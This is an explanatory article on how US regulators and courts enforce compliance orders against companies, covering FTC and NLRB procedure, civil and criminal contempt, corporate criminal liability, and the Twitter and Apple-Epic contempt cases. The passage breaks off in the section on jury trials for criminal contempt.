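# Enforcing compliance orders against companies: civil and criminal sanctions for defiance, and their use against frontier AI developers

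## How an order binds a company and what happens when it refuses

A compliance order is a binding instruction from a regulator or court for a named company to do something or stop doing something. Labour boards issue such orders to employers, and consumer agencies to advertisers. Lawmakers in the United States have proposed a similar power over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

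If a company refuses to carry out an order, the state can coerce it with a sanction that lasts or grows until it complies. The state can also punish the refusal with a sanction that remains even if the company later complies. Much of the law on the subject concerns which procedures and safeguards apply to coercion and which to punishment.

### General duties and orders to one company

Most law applies to everybody. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for instance, prohibits anyone from using unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator for consumer protection and competition, can turn that general duty into an order against a particular company. Under the procedure in the same section (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), the FTC serves a complaint on the company and holds a hearing at least thirty days later. If it concludes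 that the practice breaks the law, it issues written findings and an order to cease and desist. The FTC (2025) also describes a shorter path, in which the company signs a consent agreement, accepts a final order without admitting liability and gives up its right to go to court.

An order can expose a company to penalties for conduct that would not otherwise incur them. The FTC normally cannot collect civil penalties (money owed to the state without a criminal conviction) from an advertiser merely for deceptive advertising. It can if the advertiser is breaking a consent order, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. The current maximum for breaching a final order is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Each day that a company continues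 to disobey counts as a separate violation, so one continuing failure can cost up to about $19.4 million a year.

An order also changes what the government has to prove. A company that breaks one of the FTC's general trade rules owes a penalty only if it knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited the practice. A company can also owe a penalty for a practice that the FTC condemned in a litigated case against someone else, but the FTC must prove that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful, typically by showing that it had sent the company a copy or synopsis of the decision. Section 5 doesn't require proof of knowledge when a company violates an order against it, probably because service of the order has already given the company notice.

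A cease-and-desist order prohibits a practice, while other orders require a company to act, such as by selling off a business or rehiring a dismissed worker. Regulators also order companies to hand over information, sometimes with much lighter penalties for refusal. A company that ignores an FTC demand for a special report faces a penalty of $698 a day, starting thirty days after a notice of default. In merger cases, the FTC does not need a binding demand. The companies may decline its request for further documents, but they may not complete the merger until they have complied and a further waiting period has ended.

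### Orders that bind by themselves and orders that need a court

An FTC cease-and-desist order binds a company without a court order. The company has sixty days from service to ask a federal court of appeals to review it, and the order becomes final at the end of that period. Filing for review doesn't delay this unless the Commission, the court of appeals or the Supreme Court grants a stay, which suspends the order while the case goes on. Only orders to sell assets automatically wait until the courts have finished. If the court of appeals upholds an FTC order, it issues its own order commanding the company to obey, and a company that still refuses is then defying the court as well as the FTC.

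The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects private-sector workers' right to organise and bargain collectively, has no such power. Its procedure begins much like the FTC's. A worker files a charge, a regional office investigates, and the Board's General Counsel issues a complaint. An administrative law judge, who presides over hearings inside the agency, then hears the evidence and recommends an order, which the Board can adopt or replace. But the employer does not have to comply until a court enters the Board's order as its own decree. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Board* (2026) cites a 1938 Supreme Court decision for this point.

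To enforce an order, the National Labor Relations Board must petition a court of appeals under section 10 of the National Labor Relations Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*. The court may enforce the order, modify it or set it aside, but it must accept the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In urgent cases the Board can ask a district court for a temporary injunction as soon as it has issued a complaint. The Board cannot punish a company. Its remedies may only restore the position that would have existed without the violation, so no daily fine runs while the case is pending.

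Courts of appeals decide about 65 cases a year involving the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), nearly 80% of them in its favour, according to the NLRB's *Enforce Orders*. An employer who holds out for a court ruling will therefore probably lose, but waiting costs little beyond any back pay that accrues. *Judicial Enforcement of Orders of the NLRB* (1969), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, found that the NLRB was the only agency examined whose orders were not self-enforcing. In *Judicial Enforcement of Orders of the National Labor Relations Board*, ACUS then recommended making uncontested orders enforceable without a court ruling, because the existing practice caused delay and added no protection against ill-founded orders. Congress has not made the change.

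To try to close the gap, the Board usually asks a court to enter an employer's settlement as a judgment, even if the employer has not broken its terms. The Fourth Circuit, one of the regional courts of appeals, has ruled that it lacks jurisdiction to enter such a judgment. OnLabor's *A Troubling Holding on Jurisdiction for NLRB Consent Orders* criticises the decision. An employer in that circuit could settle, break the agreed order and face no sanction until the Board had gone back to court and won a decree.

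Both designs also require an agency that can act. The NLRB needs three of its five members to exercise its full authority. On 8 January 2026, it issued its first rulings since regaining the ability to decide cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Labor Board Gets Back in Action With Routine Decisions* (2026).

### The routes after a refusal

Suppose the FTC has ordered a company to stop charging customers for subscriptions they never requested. The order has become final and the charges continue. Enforcement against a company in this position can go through these stages, if the statute provides for them:

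1. The Attorney General sues in a federal district court for the civil penalty that the statute attaches to the breach. The court sets the amount. The company owes this money for violations it has already committed, and stopping the charges later does not cancel the debt.
2. In the same suit the court can grant an injunction, a court order to act or refrain from acting. If the company disobeys that too, the court can hold it in contempt: civil contempt to force compliance or compensate those harmed, criminal contempt to punish the disobedience.
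3. Where the legislature has made it a crime to disobey the regulator, prosecutors can charge the company with that offence. Unless the statute requires it, they need not wait for an injunction.

Not every regulator can use every route. Under Section 5, a company that breaches an FTC order faces a civil penalty but commits no crime. The NLRB cannot seek a penalty, so it must obtain a court decree and then pursue contempt if the company disobeys. The FTC is in much the same position when a company ignores one of its subpoenas. It must ask a district court to order compliance, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys that order.

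### How sure the court must be

Whoever brings the case has to prove that the company disobeyed, and American law uses three standards of proof.

Preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales staff sued for unpaid overtime and their employer replied that the law exempted them. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that preponderance is the default standard in civil litigation, so the employer had to show only that the exemption probably applied. The Court's examples of the default included an early twentieth-century suit for a civil penalty under immigration law.

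Clear and convincing evidence is a markedly higher standard, though courts don't define it as a numerical probability. The state must meet it before confining someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will, and federal courts generally require it for civil contempt.

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If a jury thinks a defendant probably committed a burglary but sees a sensible possibility that someone else did, it must acquit.

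The default standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales* that courts depart from it only when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in uncommon cases that ordinarily involve "unusual coercive action" by the government against an individual, such as taking away citizenship. A claim for money does not ordinarily qualify. Unless Congress has provided otherwise, a company facing a penalty of many millions of dollars can therefore lose under the same standard as an employer in an overtime dispute.

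### What turns on the civil or criminal label

Calling a sanction criminal affects the company's rights as well as the standard of proof. As the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* explains, a company on trial for a crime has most of the rights of a human defendant, including counsel, a jury, the chance to confront witnesses and protection against double jeopardy. The notable exception is the privilege against self-incrimination.

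In civil cases, the right to a jury comes from the Seventh Amendment, which applies to "Suits at common law". Lawyers disagree about which cases that phrase includes. Some employers argue that it includes unfair-labour-practice cases, so the NLRB's in-house hearings deprive them of their right to a jury.

Whether a sanction is civil or criminal also affects what must be proved about the company's state of mind. Most offences of defying an order require wilfulness, which usually means knowing that the law forbids the conduct. A civil penalty under section 5 requires only a breach of the final order.

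A regulator that wants criminal charges also gives up control of the case, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a corporation and courts seldom review its decision. The regulator must persuade prosecutors, who under their guidelines should consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company has a record of misconduct, how far it cooperated and what collateral damage a prosecution would cause. The division is less clear for contempt, since the NLRB's own lawyers conduct both civil and criminal contempt cases.

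Until recently, FTC commissioners also had more protection from the President than prosecutors did, because he could remove them only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar provisions at other agencies, including the NLRB, as now legally precarious. A company under an FTC order thus faces civil enforcers who, like prosecutors, answer to the President.

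### How a company can be guilty

Criminal charges against a company raise two difficulties, according to the online textbook Open Casebook, because a corporation has no mind to form a guilty intention and no body to imprison. Federal courts dealt with the first by borrowing a rule from tort law that makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. The Supreme Court applied this rule to criminal law in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. Critics complain that the Court gave little reason for extending a rule about civil liability to criminal guilt.

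Under the federal rule, a company is guilty of a crime that an officer, employee or agent commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's knowledge counts as the company's, and having forbidden the act is not a defence.

Where disobeying a shutdown order is a crime, a company can be guilty even if its directors told everyone to comply. For example, a regulator might order a chemical plant to close a production line, and a shift manager who has read the order might keep the line running to meet a delivery date. The law is less certain if the company's lawyers have read the order but the operators running the line have never heard of it, because guilt then depends on combining what several employees knew and did.

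Under many US state codes, by contrast, a company's guilt may depend on misconduct by senior management. English law traditionally held a company guilty only through its "directing mind and will", a narrow test that Parliament loosened for economic crimes in 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the looser test to every offence from 29 June 2026 (CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). A company is now liable if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within actual or apparent authority. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns that having reasonable procedures in place is no defence. The shift manager at the chemical plant might be too junior to make the company guilty in England, though not in a US federal court.

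Courts cannot imprison a company, which makes sentencing difficult. They can instead fine it, put it on probation, confiscate its property, order it to compensate victims or bar it from certain kinds of business. The federal sentencing guidelines even recommend that a court take all the assets of a company run for criminal purposes, if the statutory maximum allows. Few cases get that far, because most prosecuted companies plead guilty or agree to terms for deferring the prosecution.

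Only people can be imprisoned. Employees who commit the crime are liable alongside the company, and under a few public-welfare statutes so is a responsible manager who failed to prevent it. To force compliance, a judge can jail a defiant individual until that person obeys, but can pressure the company itself only by taking its money or restricting its business.

### Defiance, mistake and lawful challenge

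Defiance is knowing failure to carry out a binding order. Much non-compliance is not defiance. For example, a company may misread an ambiguous order in good faith. That mistake will usually defeat a charge that requires wilfulness. In a civil penalty case under section 5, the company has still broken the order, but the mistake can persuade the court to set a low penalty, since Congress fixed only the maximum.

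A company that carries out nine of an order's ten requirements has breached the remaining one, and the FTC can seek a penalty for it. Whether the company has defied the order depends on why it didn't meet that requirement. Deciding to ignore it is defiance, but missing it because a contractor delivered late may not be.

A company can also contest an order without disobeying it. It can petition for review of an FTC order and ask the Commission for a stay. If the Commission refuses, or does not decide within thirty days, the company can ask the court of appeals for one. If circumstances change later, the company can ask the Commission to reopen the order, and the Commission must decide within 120 days.

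Under labour law, an employer that believes the NLRB wrongly certified a union cannot appeal the certification directly. The lawful way to challenge it is to refuse to bargain, let the Board find an unfair labour practice, and contest the resulting order in court. The Board recently declined to make an employer pay compensatory damages for such a refusal, reasoning that the threat of damages would deter others from seeking review, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB's Cemex Decision and Other Key Labor Developments*. A company that refused to comply with a final FTC order, without a stay, would risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

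## Civil contempt: forcing a company to comply

If a company keeps disobeying after a regulator has obtained an injunction or a court decree, the regulator can ask a judge to hold the company in civil contempt. Private companies can also seek contempt findings. In the most important pending case, the video game developer Epic Games is defending a contempt finding it won against Apple, and the Supreme Court will hear argument in January 2027.

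The party that won the order files a motion describing the disobedience, the company responds, and a judge, often the one who issued the order, decides without a jury. The company has a right to notice and a hearing, but not to the protections of a criminal trial.

### What the other side must prove

The party seeking contempt must show by clear and convincing evidence that the order was valid and clear, and that the company knew about it and broke it.

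A company generally cannot defend itself by arguing that the order was wrong, so validity seldom takes up much of the hearing. More disputes are about whether the order was clear. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires judges to state an injunction's terms specifically and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without relying on another document. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award but declined to explain what that meant when the union's lawyer asked. The Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding because the union could not tell what the judge wanted it to do.

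Knowledge of the order is usually easy to prove, because a company that took part in the case can hardly deny knowing the result. An injunction binds the company, its officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone who actively helps them, once they have actual notice of it.

In its December 2025 opinion in the Epic case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defined civil contempt as disobeying a specific and definite order by failing to take all reasonable steps within one's power to comply. The opinion is included in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate*. Under earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, a few technical violations do not amount to contempt if the company made every reasonable effort to comply. Suppose a judge orders a retailer to delete certain customer records from forty databases. The retailer has probably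 complied well enough if it searches carefully and overlooks one old backup, but not if it skips ten databases because deletion is expensive.

### Good intentions and unclear orders

The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949) that a company can be in civil contempt without meaning to disobey. A federal court had ordered a paper company to follow the minimum-wage, overtime and record-keeping rules of federal labour law. The company kept underpaying its workers through new schemes, such as disguising wages as bonuses and classing some employees as managers. The trial judge declined to hold it in contempt for these schemes, partly because the violations were not wilful.

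The Supreme Court disagreed. Civil contempt exists to enforce the order and repair the harm, and workers lose the same wages whether their employer underpaid them deliberately or by accident. Wilfulness matters for criminal contempt, which is meant to punish. The Court also rejected the company's argument that the injunction had not specifically forbidden its schemes. If that were a defence, the company could invent a new scheme each time a judge banned the last one, and the workers would never get their money. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he thought a court should make its orders precise before enforcing them strictly.

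In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a judge may hold someone in civil contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred what they did. A bankruptcy court had wiped out Bradley Taggart's debts, and some former business associates then tried to collect legal fees from him, believing that the order did not cover those fees. One lower court had applied a test close to strict liability, under which their belief was irrelevant. Another had excused them because their belief was sincere, even if it was unreasonable. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches.

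The test is objective. Suppose a judge orders a company to stop advertising a food supplement, and the company keeps emailing existing customers about it. If reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the emails count as advertising, there is a fair ground of doubt and the company is not in contempt. If the judge defined advertising to include email, the marketing director's sincere belief that the emails didn't count is no defense.

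The Court added in *Taggart*, however, that bad faith may justify civil contempt sanctions, and that good faith may affect which sanction is appropriate. It did not explain how far bad faith can make up for unclear wording in an order. Apple and Epic are now arguing about roughly that question.

### When a company cannot comply

A person who presently cannot comply with an order also has a defence to civil contempt. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a court had ordered a businessman to hand over corporate records to the tax authorities. He failed to produce them and swore that he did not have them, but refused to answer questions about this, invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court accepted that inability is a defence, because pressure achieves nothing if compliance is impossible, but held that the person must produce evidence of it and that invoking the privilege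 is no substitute. Rylander also could not use the contempt hearing to dispute that he had possessed the records when the court ordered him to produce them, because he should have raised that earlier.

This places the burden of explaining what went wrong on the company, which has the best access to the facts. A manufacturer that says it cannot recall a product because it lost its sales records must show that it lost them and looked for other ways to trace the buyers. Expense and inconvenience do not count as inability to comply. Lower courts also generally will not excuse a company that deliberately made compliance impossible.

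### How a judge sets the fine

A court can impose civil contempt sanctions to compensate the party harmed by the disobedience or to make the company obey. Compensation requires evidence of that party's actual loss. A coercive fine usually goes to the government, and its size depends on what it will take to secure compliance. The company must be able to avoid or end the fine by complying, which is called purging the contempt. Under *Bagwell*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a fine that neither compensates anyone nor can be purged is a criminal punishment.

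*United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) is the main authority on the size of coercive fines. The federal government had taken control of most of the country's soft-coal mines during a labour dispute. When the miners' union threatened to strike in November 1946, a judge ordered it not to. The miners walked out anyway, and the judge fined the union $3.5 million.

The Supreme Court explained that a judge setting a coercive fine must consider how serious the harm from continued disobedience would be, how likely the fine is to bring about compliance, and what financial resources the defendant has. The Court found a flat $3.5 million fine excessive as punishment and reduced it to $700,000. The union would owe the remaining $2.8 million only if it failed to comply fully within five days of the Court's mandate, the formal notice that puts a ruling into effect.

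A judge can easily set a daily fine too low. If a company earns $1 million a day from a product that a court has ordered it to withdraw, a fine of $50,000 a day merely reduces its profit. The judge may not know the company's earnings, and may not want to start with a huge fine that proves unnecessary. One solution is to start low and raise the fine quickly.

### The Twitter fine

Chief Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington used the threat of escalating fines to press Twitter to comply with a warrant. Federal prosecutors had obtained the warrant for data from Donald Trump's account, along with an order forbidding the company to tell anyone about it. Twitter challenged the secrecy order but not the warrant, and withheld the data past the deadline while it argued. At a hearing on 7 February 2023, the judge held Twitter in contempt and gave it until 5 p.m. that day to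 comply. After that it would owe $50,000 for the first day, and the daily fine would double every day.

Twitter finished handing over the data on the evening of 9 February, as the third day of fines was running. It owed $50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000 = $350,000. In general, the total after *n* days is:

$50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

| Day | Fine for that day | Total owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
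| 3 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| 10 | $25.6 million | $51.15 million |
| 20 | $26.2 billion | $52.4 billion |

At a constant $50,000 a day, Twitter would have owed $1 million after twenty days. With the fine doubling daily, it would have owed more than the $44 billion Elon Musk had paid for the company a few months earlier. The company in the earlier example, which gains $1 million a day from disobedience, would lose money each day from the sixth day on.

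The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the fine in July 2023. The judges considered a doubling schedule unusual and thought it would generally need an upper limit. But Twitter had not objected to the formula in time, and $350,000 was not unreasonable for a company worth about $40 billion. The decision supports a steep fine that brought compliance within three days. It probably would not support one that had run for three weeks, because the total would be out of all proportion to the company's means.

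### Apple's response to the 2021 injunction

Twitter knew exactly what the court wanted. Apple's case is harder because Apple and the judge disagreed about what the order required.

Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on digital goods that customers buy inside iPhone apps. In 2020 Epic added its own payment system to its game Fortnite, Apple removed the game from the App Store, and Epic sued. According to The News' *Apple vs Epic*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on nine of ten claims in 2021. The tenth concerned Apple's "anti-steering" rules, which barred developers from directing customers to other ways of paying. She found these rules violated California's unfair competition law because they kept customers from making an informed choice.

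Under her injunction, Apple could not prohibit developers from including in their apps "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to outside payment systems. The injunction did not mention fees. Apple had never allowed purchases through such links, so it had never charged for them.

According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, Apple compared two ways of complying in 2023. It could charge no commission on purchases made through outside links but tightly restrict how the links looked and where they appeared, or it could charge 27% and relax most of the restrictions. Apple eventually combined the 27% commission with the tight restrictions.

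Apple arrived at 27% by subtracting 3 percentage points from its usual 30% commission to reflect the cost of processing payments. But it knew that processing would cost developers more than 3%. On a $10 purchase inside the app, Apple keeps $3 and the developer gets $7. On the same purchase through an outside link, Apple would take $2.70, and if processing cost 3.5%, the developer would be left with $6.95. Developers would therefore earn less by offering the link, even if every customer who clicked it completed the purchase.

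Many customers would not. Apple studied what it called "breakage", the share of buyers who give up partway because the outside website is less convenient. It calculated how much breakage would make outside links a worse deal for developers than paying the full commission. Its restrictions then made the links inconvenient in several ways:

- Developers could use only a "plain button" whose background matched the page, which made the button itself invisible.
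- They had to choose the text from five templates.
- They could not put the link on any page where customers were buying through Apple.
- Customers who clicked the link saw a full warning about leaving the app. Apple employees had discussed how to make this screen "scarier".
- The link could not log customers in automatically on the developer's website.

On 16 January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the parties' appeals over the original ruling, and Apple launched the programme the same day. It also told Judge Gonzalez Rogers in a court filing that it had complied.

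### The contempt finding

Two months later, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction. After six days of hearings in May 2024, she suspected that Apple had invented a justification for use in the litigation, and ordered it to hand over all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them, but withdrew or lost most of these claims. The hearings resumed for three days in February 2025.

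The documents suggested that Apple had chosen the 27% rate in July 2023, six months before the date of the report it cited as the basis for the rate, which was by a consultancy, Analysis Group, and dated January 2024. The judge called Apple's reliance on the report a sham. According to MacRumors' *Apple Fights Back Against Epic's Bid to Kill Supreme Court Appeal* (2026), she also accused a finance executive of giving testimony "replete with misdirection and outright lies" about when Apple had made the decision.

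On 30 April 2025, she held Apple in civil contempt. She found that Apple had violated the injunction wilfully, although civil contempt does not require wilfulness, and that there was no evidence that any developer had chosen to use outside links and pay the commission. She separately referred Apple and the executive to prosecutors for possible criminal contempt. She permanently banned Apple from doing six things, rather than setting a daily fine. Five concerned the links, including their design, the warning screen and which developers could use them. The sixth was charging any commission or fee on purchases outside an app. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, Apple had collected nothing on such purchases since her order.

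The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025. Apple mainly argued that the injunction did not mention commissions. The court answered that "prohibit" can mean to severely hinder as well as to forbid, and that a high enough commission has the same effect as a ban. It compared Apple's commission with Maryland's early nineteenth-century tax on the Bank of the United States, which the Supreme Court struck down because a power to tax could become a power to destroy. It also relied on *McComb* in holding that Apple could not escape contempt just because the judge had not specifically forbidden its scheme.

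The court held that the invisible button and the five templates broke the letter of the injunction, which required Apple to allow buttons and "other calls to action" as well as links. For the remaining link restrictions, such as the warning screen, the court was willing to assume that Apple had complied with the injunction's letter. It still held Apple in contempt over them for deliberately defeating the injunction's purpose.

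Apple also argued that the restrictions protected customers' privacy and security. The court considered this irrelevant, since a company may not do what an injunction forbids, even for a good reason. The trial judge had also found the explanation to be a pretext. For example, Apple had said that links which automatically log customers in could leak private information, but it allowed developers to use such links for other purposes.

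### Why the ban on all commissions failed

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple but sided with it on part of the sanction. The court ruled that the permanent ban on commissions was more like a criminal punishment than a civil contempt sanction, because it neither compensated Epic nor coerced Apple into complying.

Compensating Epic would have required measuring its loss, which the judges thought was probably impossible. Nobody could know how many developers would have linked to Epic's online store if Apple had obeyed, or how many customers would have bought something there.

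Apple could do nothing to end the ban, so the ban was not coercive. The original injunction prohibited only commissions high enough to deter developers from using outside links. Apple could have complied with it by replacing its 27% commission with a small, reasonable one, but the ban would have remained.

The link rules were also permanent, but the Ninth Circuit upheld most of them because they spelled out what the injunction already required. It narrowed them where they went further. For instance, it allowed Apple to stop developers from making their own payment links more prominent than Apple's, as long as developers could make them equally prominent. It also rejected a rule requiring Apple to allow outside links for developers in its video and news programmes, at least until the trial judge made further findings. She had previously found that excluding those developers did not in itself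 violate the injunction.

The Ninth Circuit described two ways to fix the commission ban. The trial judge could rewrite the injunction to restrict commissions, as long as the new restriction addressed the original harm to customers' informed choice. Or she could keep the ban as a contempt sanction but make it conditional, for example by forbidding all commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one, with support from an independent expert, and she approved it.

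A conditional ban could have the same immediate effect as the original one, because the Ninth Circuit recommended that Apple charge nothing until the trial judge approves a fee. The legal difference is that Apple could end a conditional ban by its own actions.

The court also suggested that the fee cover the costs genuinely necessary to coordinate outside links, plus some compensation for the intellectual property directly used in purchases made through those links. Its guidance on security and privacy is hard to reconcile. The judges gave an example of a valid conditional ban, which would last until Apple proposed a fee based on its actual costs of protecting users' security and privacy. A few pages later, they recommended that Apple receive no commission for those features.

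Apple has tried to delay the fee proceedings while it appeals. Justice Elena Kagan paused them for a day in August 2026 and then refused a longer stay, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026).

### Whether breaking the spirit of an order is enough

The Ninth Circuit had already held in 2014 that a party can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction. In that case, the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd had been ordered to keep away from Japanese whaling ships, and its American organisation then transferred ships and equipment to foreign affiliates, which continued the campaign. In Apple's case, the court applied the same principle to a company that adopts a "dubiously literal" reading of an order to evade its goals.

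In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit panel saw no reasonable probability that four justices, the number required, would vote to hear Apple's appeal. On 30 June, the Supreme Court agreed to hear it. The question in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether a court may find civil contempt based on an injunction's spirit when the injunction does not mention the conduct, or only when the order "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue". The justices declined to consider a second question, about whether the injunction should protect developers other than Epic, and they will not decide what fee Apple can charge.

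Apple argues that companies need to know in advance what an order forbids. It says a test based on an order's spirit lets judges hold companies in contempt for conduct they dislike but did not prohibit, contrary to Rule 65's requirement that injunctions be specific. Apple also relies on *Taggart*. PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt* reports Apple's claim that for more than 140 years courts have found civil contempt only where there was no fair ground of doubt about a violation. Apple argues that there was plenty of doubt here, because the injunction did not mention commissions and Epic has conceded that the judge did not explicitly ban a new fee.

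Epic accepts the "fair ground of doubt" test but argues that Apple fails it. According to *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* (Atkins, 2026), Epic told the justices that Apple deliberately tried to get around the injunction, and that Apple's proposed rule would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". The Court raised the same concern in *McComb*.

The Justice Department takes a position between the two. Koenig's *DOJ Partially Backs Apple In Epic High Court Contempt Case* (2026) reports that the department told the Court the Ninth Circuit was wrong to fault Apple for the 27% commission, but supported other parts of the contempt order. The News reports that these include the finding on plain buttons. On the general question, the department sided with Apple, arguing that violating the spirit of an injunction does not meet the standard for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs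 show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). Its brief formally supports neither party, and it has asked to take part in the oral argument. The federal government often relies on contempt to enforce orders it has won, so the limit it endorsed would restrict its own power as well as Epic's.

Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Microsoft and Spotify have backed Epic by asking the Court to uphold the contempt ruling, according to *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026).

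Apple also contends that other appeals courts look only at the "four corners" of an order, meaning its text, while Epic denies that the courts are split, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge To Contempt Order* explains. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, supports Apple's account and describes the text-based rule as the majority approach. The Ninth Circuit was not persuaded, and quoted a 1995 opinion from another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, which warned that reading injunctions too literally would fill them with loopholes.

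Apple might be in contempt even if it wins on the legal test. The invisible buttons and the five templates would still violate the injunction's text as the Ninth Circuit read it. The warning screen and the other link restrictions would be harder to defend as grounds for contempt, because the Ninth Circuit relied on the injunction's purpose when it ruled on them.

The justices could rule either way on the commission. Epic can argue that charging a prohibitive fee is a way of prohibiting something, so the injunction's text already covered it. Apple can point to a footnote in which the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the text "does not address commissions at all". If the word "prohibit" leaves a fair ground of doubt, the justices will have to decide whether evidence that Apple deliberately set out to defeat the injunction can overcome that doubt. *Taggart* offers some support for both sides,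 since the Court adopted an objective test but left a role for bad faith.

The Court is due to hear argument on 11 January 2027. If it limits contempt to conduct that an order's text clearly prohibits, regulators and other litigants will have to ask for longer and more detailed orders, and return to court for amendments when a company finds a gap. If it allows contempt for violating an order's spirit, companies will bear more of the risk of ambiguity. They can reduce that risk by asking the judge to clarify the order before they act, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *McComb*. Apple spent months in 2023 studying how a 27% commission would affect its revenue, then launched the programme and told the judge afterwards.

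## Criminal contempt: punishing past disobedience

Apple kept its 27% commission in place for more than a year. If it had dropped the commission the day before the judge ruled, she would have had little left to coerce the company to do. Punishing it for that period would have required a conviction for criminal contempt.

Section 401 of the federal criminal code (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Power of court*, 2021) allows federal courts to punish disobedience of their lawful orders with a fine, imprisonment or both, and sets no maximum. It covers only court orders, so a company that ignores an FTC order commits criminal contempt only if it also disobeys a court order to comply.

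Salesmen for the Holland Furnace Company posed as inspectors, took apart homeowners' furnaces and refused to put them back together, claiming they were dangerous. The FTC ordered the company to stop, and in 1959 the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered it to obey the FTC while the company's appeal was pending. The company carried on, and the court convicted it of criminal contempt, fined it $100,000 and sentenced its former president, P. T. Cheff, to six months in prison.

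### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the court made a lawful and reasonably specific order, that the company broke it, and that it did so wilfully.

At least one large prosecution has failed because the order was not specific enough. The decree that broke up the AT&T telephone monopoly barred the new regional phone companies from providing "information services". In 1993 a judge convicted one of them, NYNEX, of criminal contempt and fined it $1 million because a subsidiary had sold computer services to another phone company, MCI. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the conviction later that year, holding that the decree did not clearly cover what the subsidiary had sold.

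Criminal contempt differs from civil contempt mainly in requiring wilfulness. In the early 1970s, Greyhound was under a court order enforcing the Interstate Commerce Commission's requirement that it restore the bus connections it had cut with a small Oregon rival. It did too little to comply, and a judge convicted it of criminal contempt. The appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction in 1974 and defined a wilful violation as a deliberate act by someone who knows, or should reasonably be aware, that it is wrongful. Other courts word the test differently, and some ask whether the accused deliberately or recklessly disregarded the order.

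The retailer in the earlier example must delete customer records from forty databases. If a manager reads the order and skips ten databases because deletion is expensive, the retailer could be guilty of criminal contempt. If an engineer misses the ten because he doesn't know they exist, the retailer may still be in civil contempt for searching carelessly, but it probably has not acted wilfully.

### How a case gets to trial

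Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which appears in Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 42*, sets out the procedure for disobedience that happens outside the courtroom:

1. The court gives the accused notice, either in open court, in an order to come and explain the conduct, or in an arrest order. The notice must give the time and place of the trial, describe the essential facts and identify the charge as criminal contempt. It must also leave reasonable time to prepare a defence.
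2. The court asks a government attorney to prosecute, unless the interest of justice requires someone else.
3. If the government declines, the court must appoint another attorney.
4. The case goes to trial, with a jury if federal law provides for one and otherwise before a judge alone.

Prosecutors do not need an indictment from a grand jury, the panel that approves charges in most serious federal cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indirect Criminal Contempt* cites a 1958 Supreme Court decision for this rule.

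An appeals court may vacate a punishment if the judge did not follow the rule. In a case published by FindLaw, a judge held a Mr Goheen in contempt and six months later ordered him to do 100 hours of pro bono service. The Tenth Circuit, another regional appeals court, found that the order was a punishment and vacated it because the judge had neither given adequate notice nor appointed a prosecutor.

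### When a company gets a jury

Judges once tried even serious criminal contempts without a jury. In *Bloom v. Illinois* (1968), a judge had sentenced a man to two years in prison for asking a court to approve a will that he knew was forged. The Supreme Court held that criminal contempt is "a crime in the ordinary sense", so a serious case requires a jury. A case counts as serious if the prison sentence is longer than six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Versus Civil Contempt*. Cheff, the furnace company's president, was sentenced to exactly six months without a jury, and the Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 1966.

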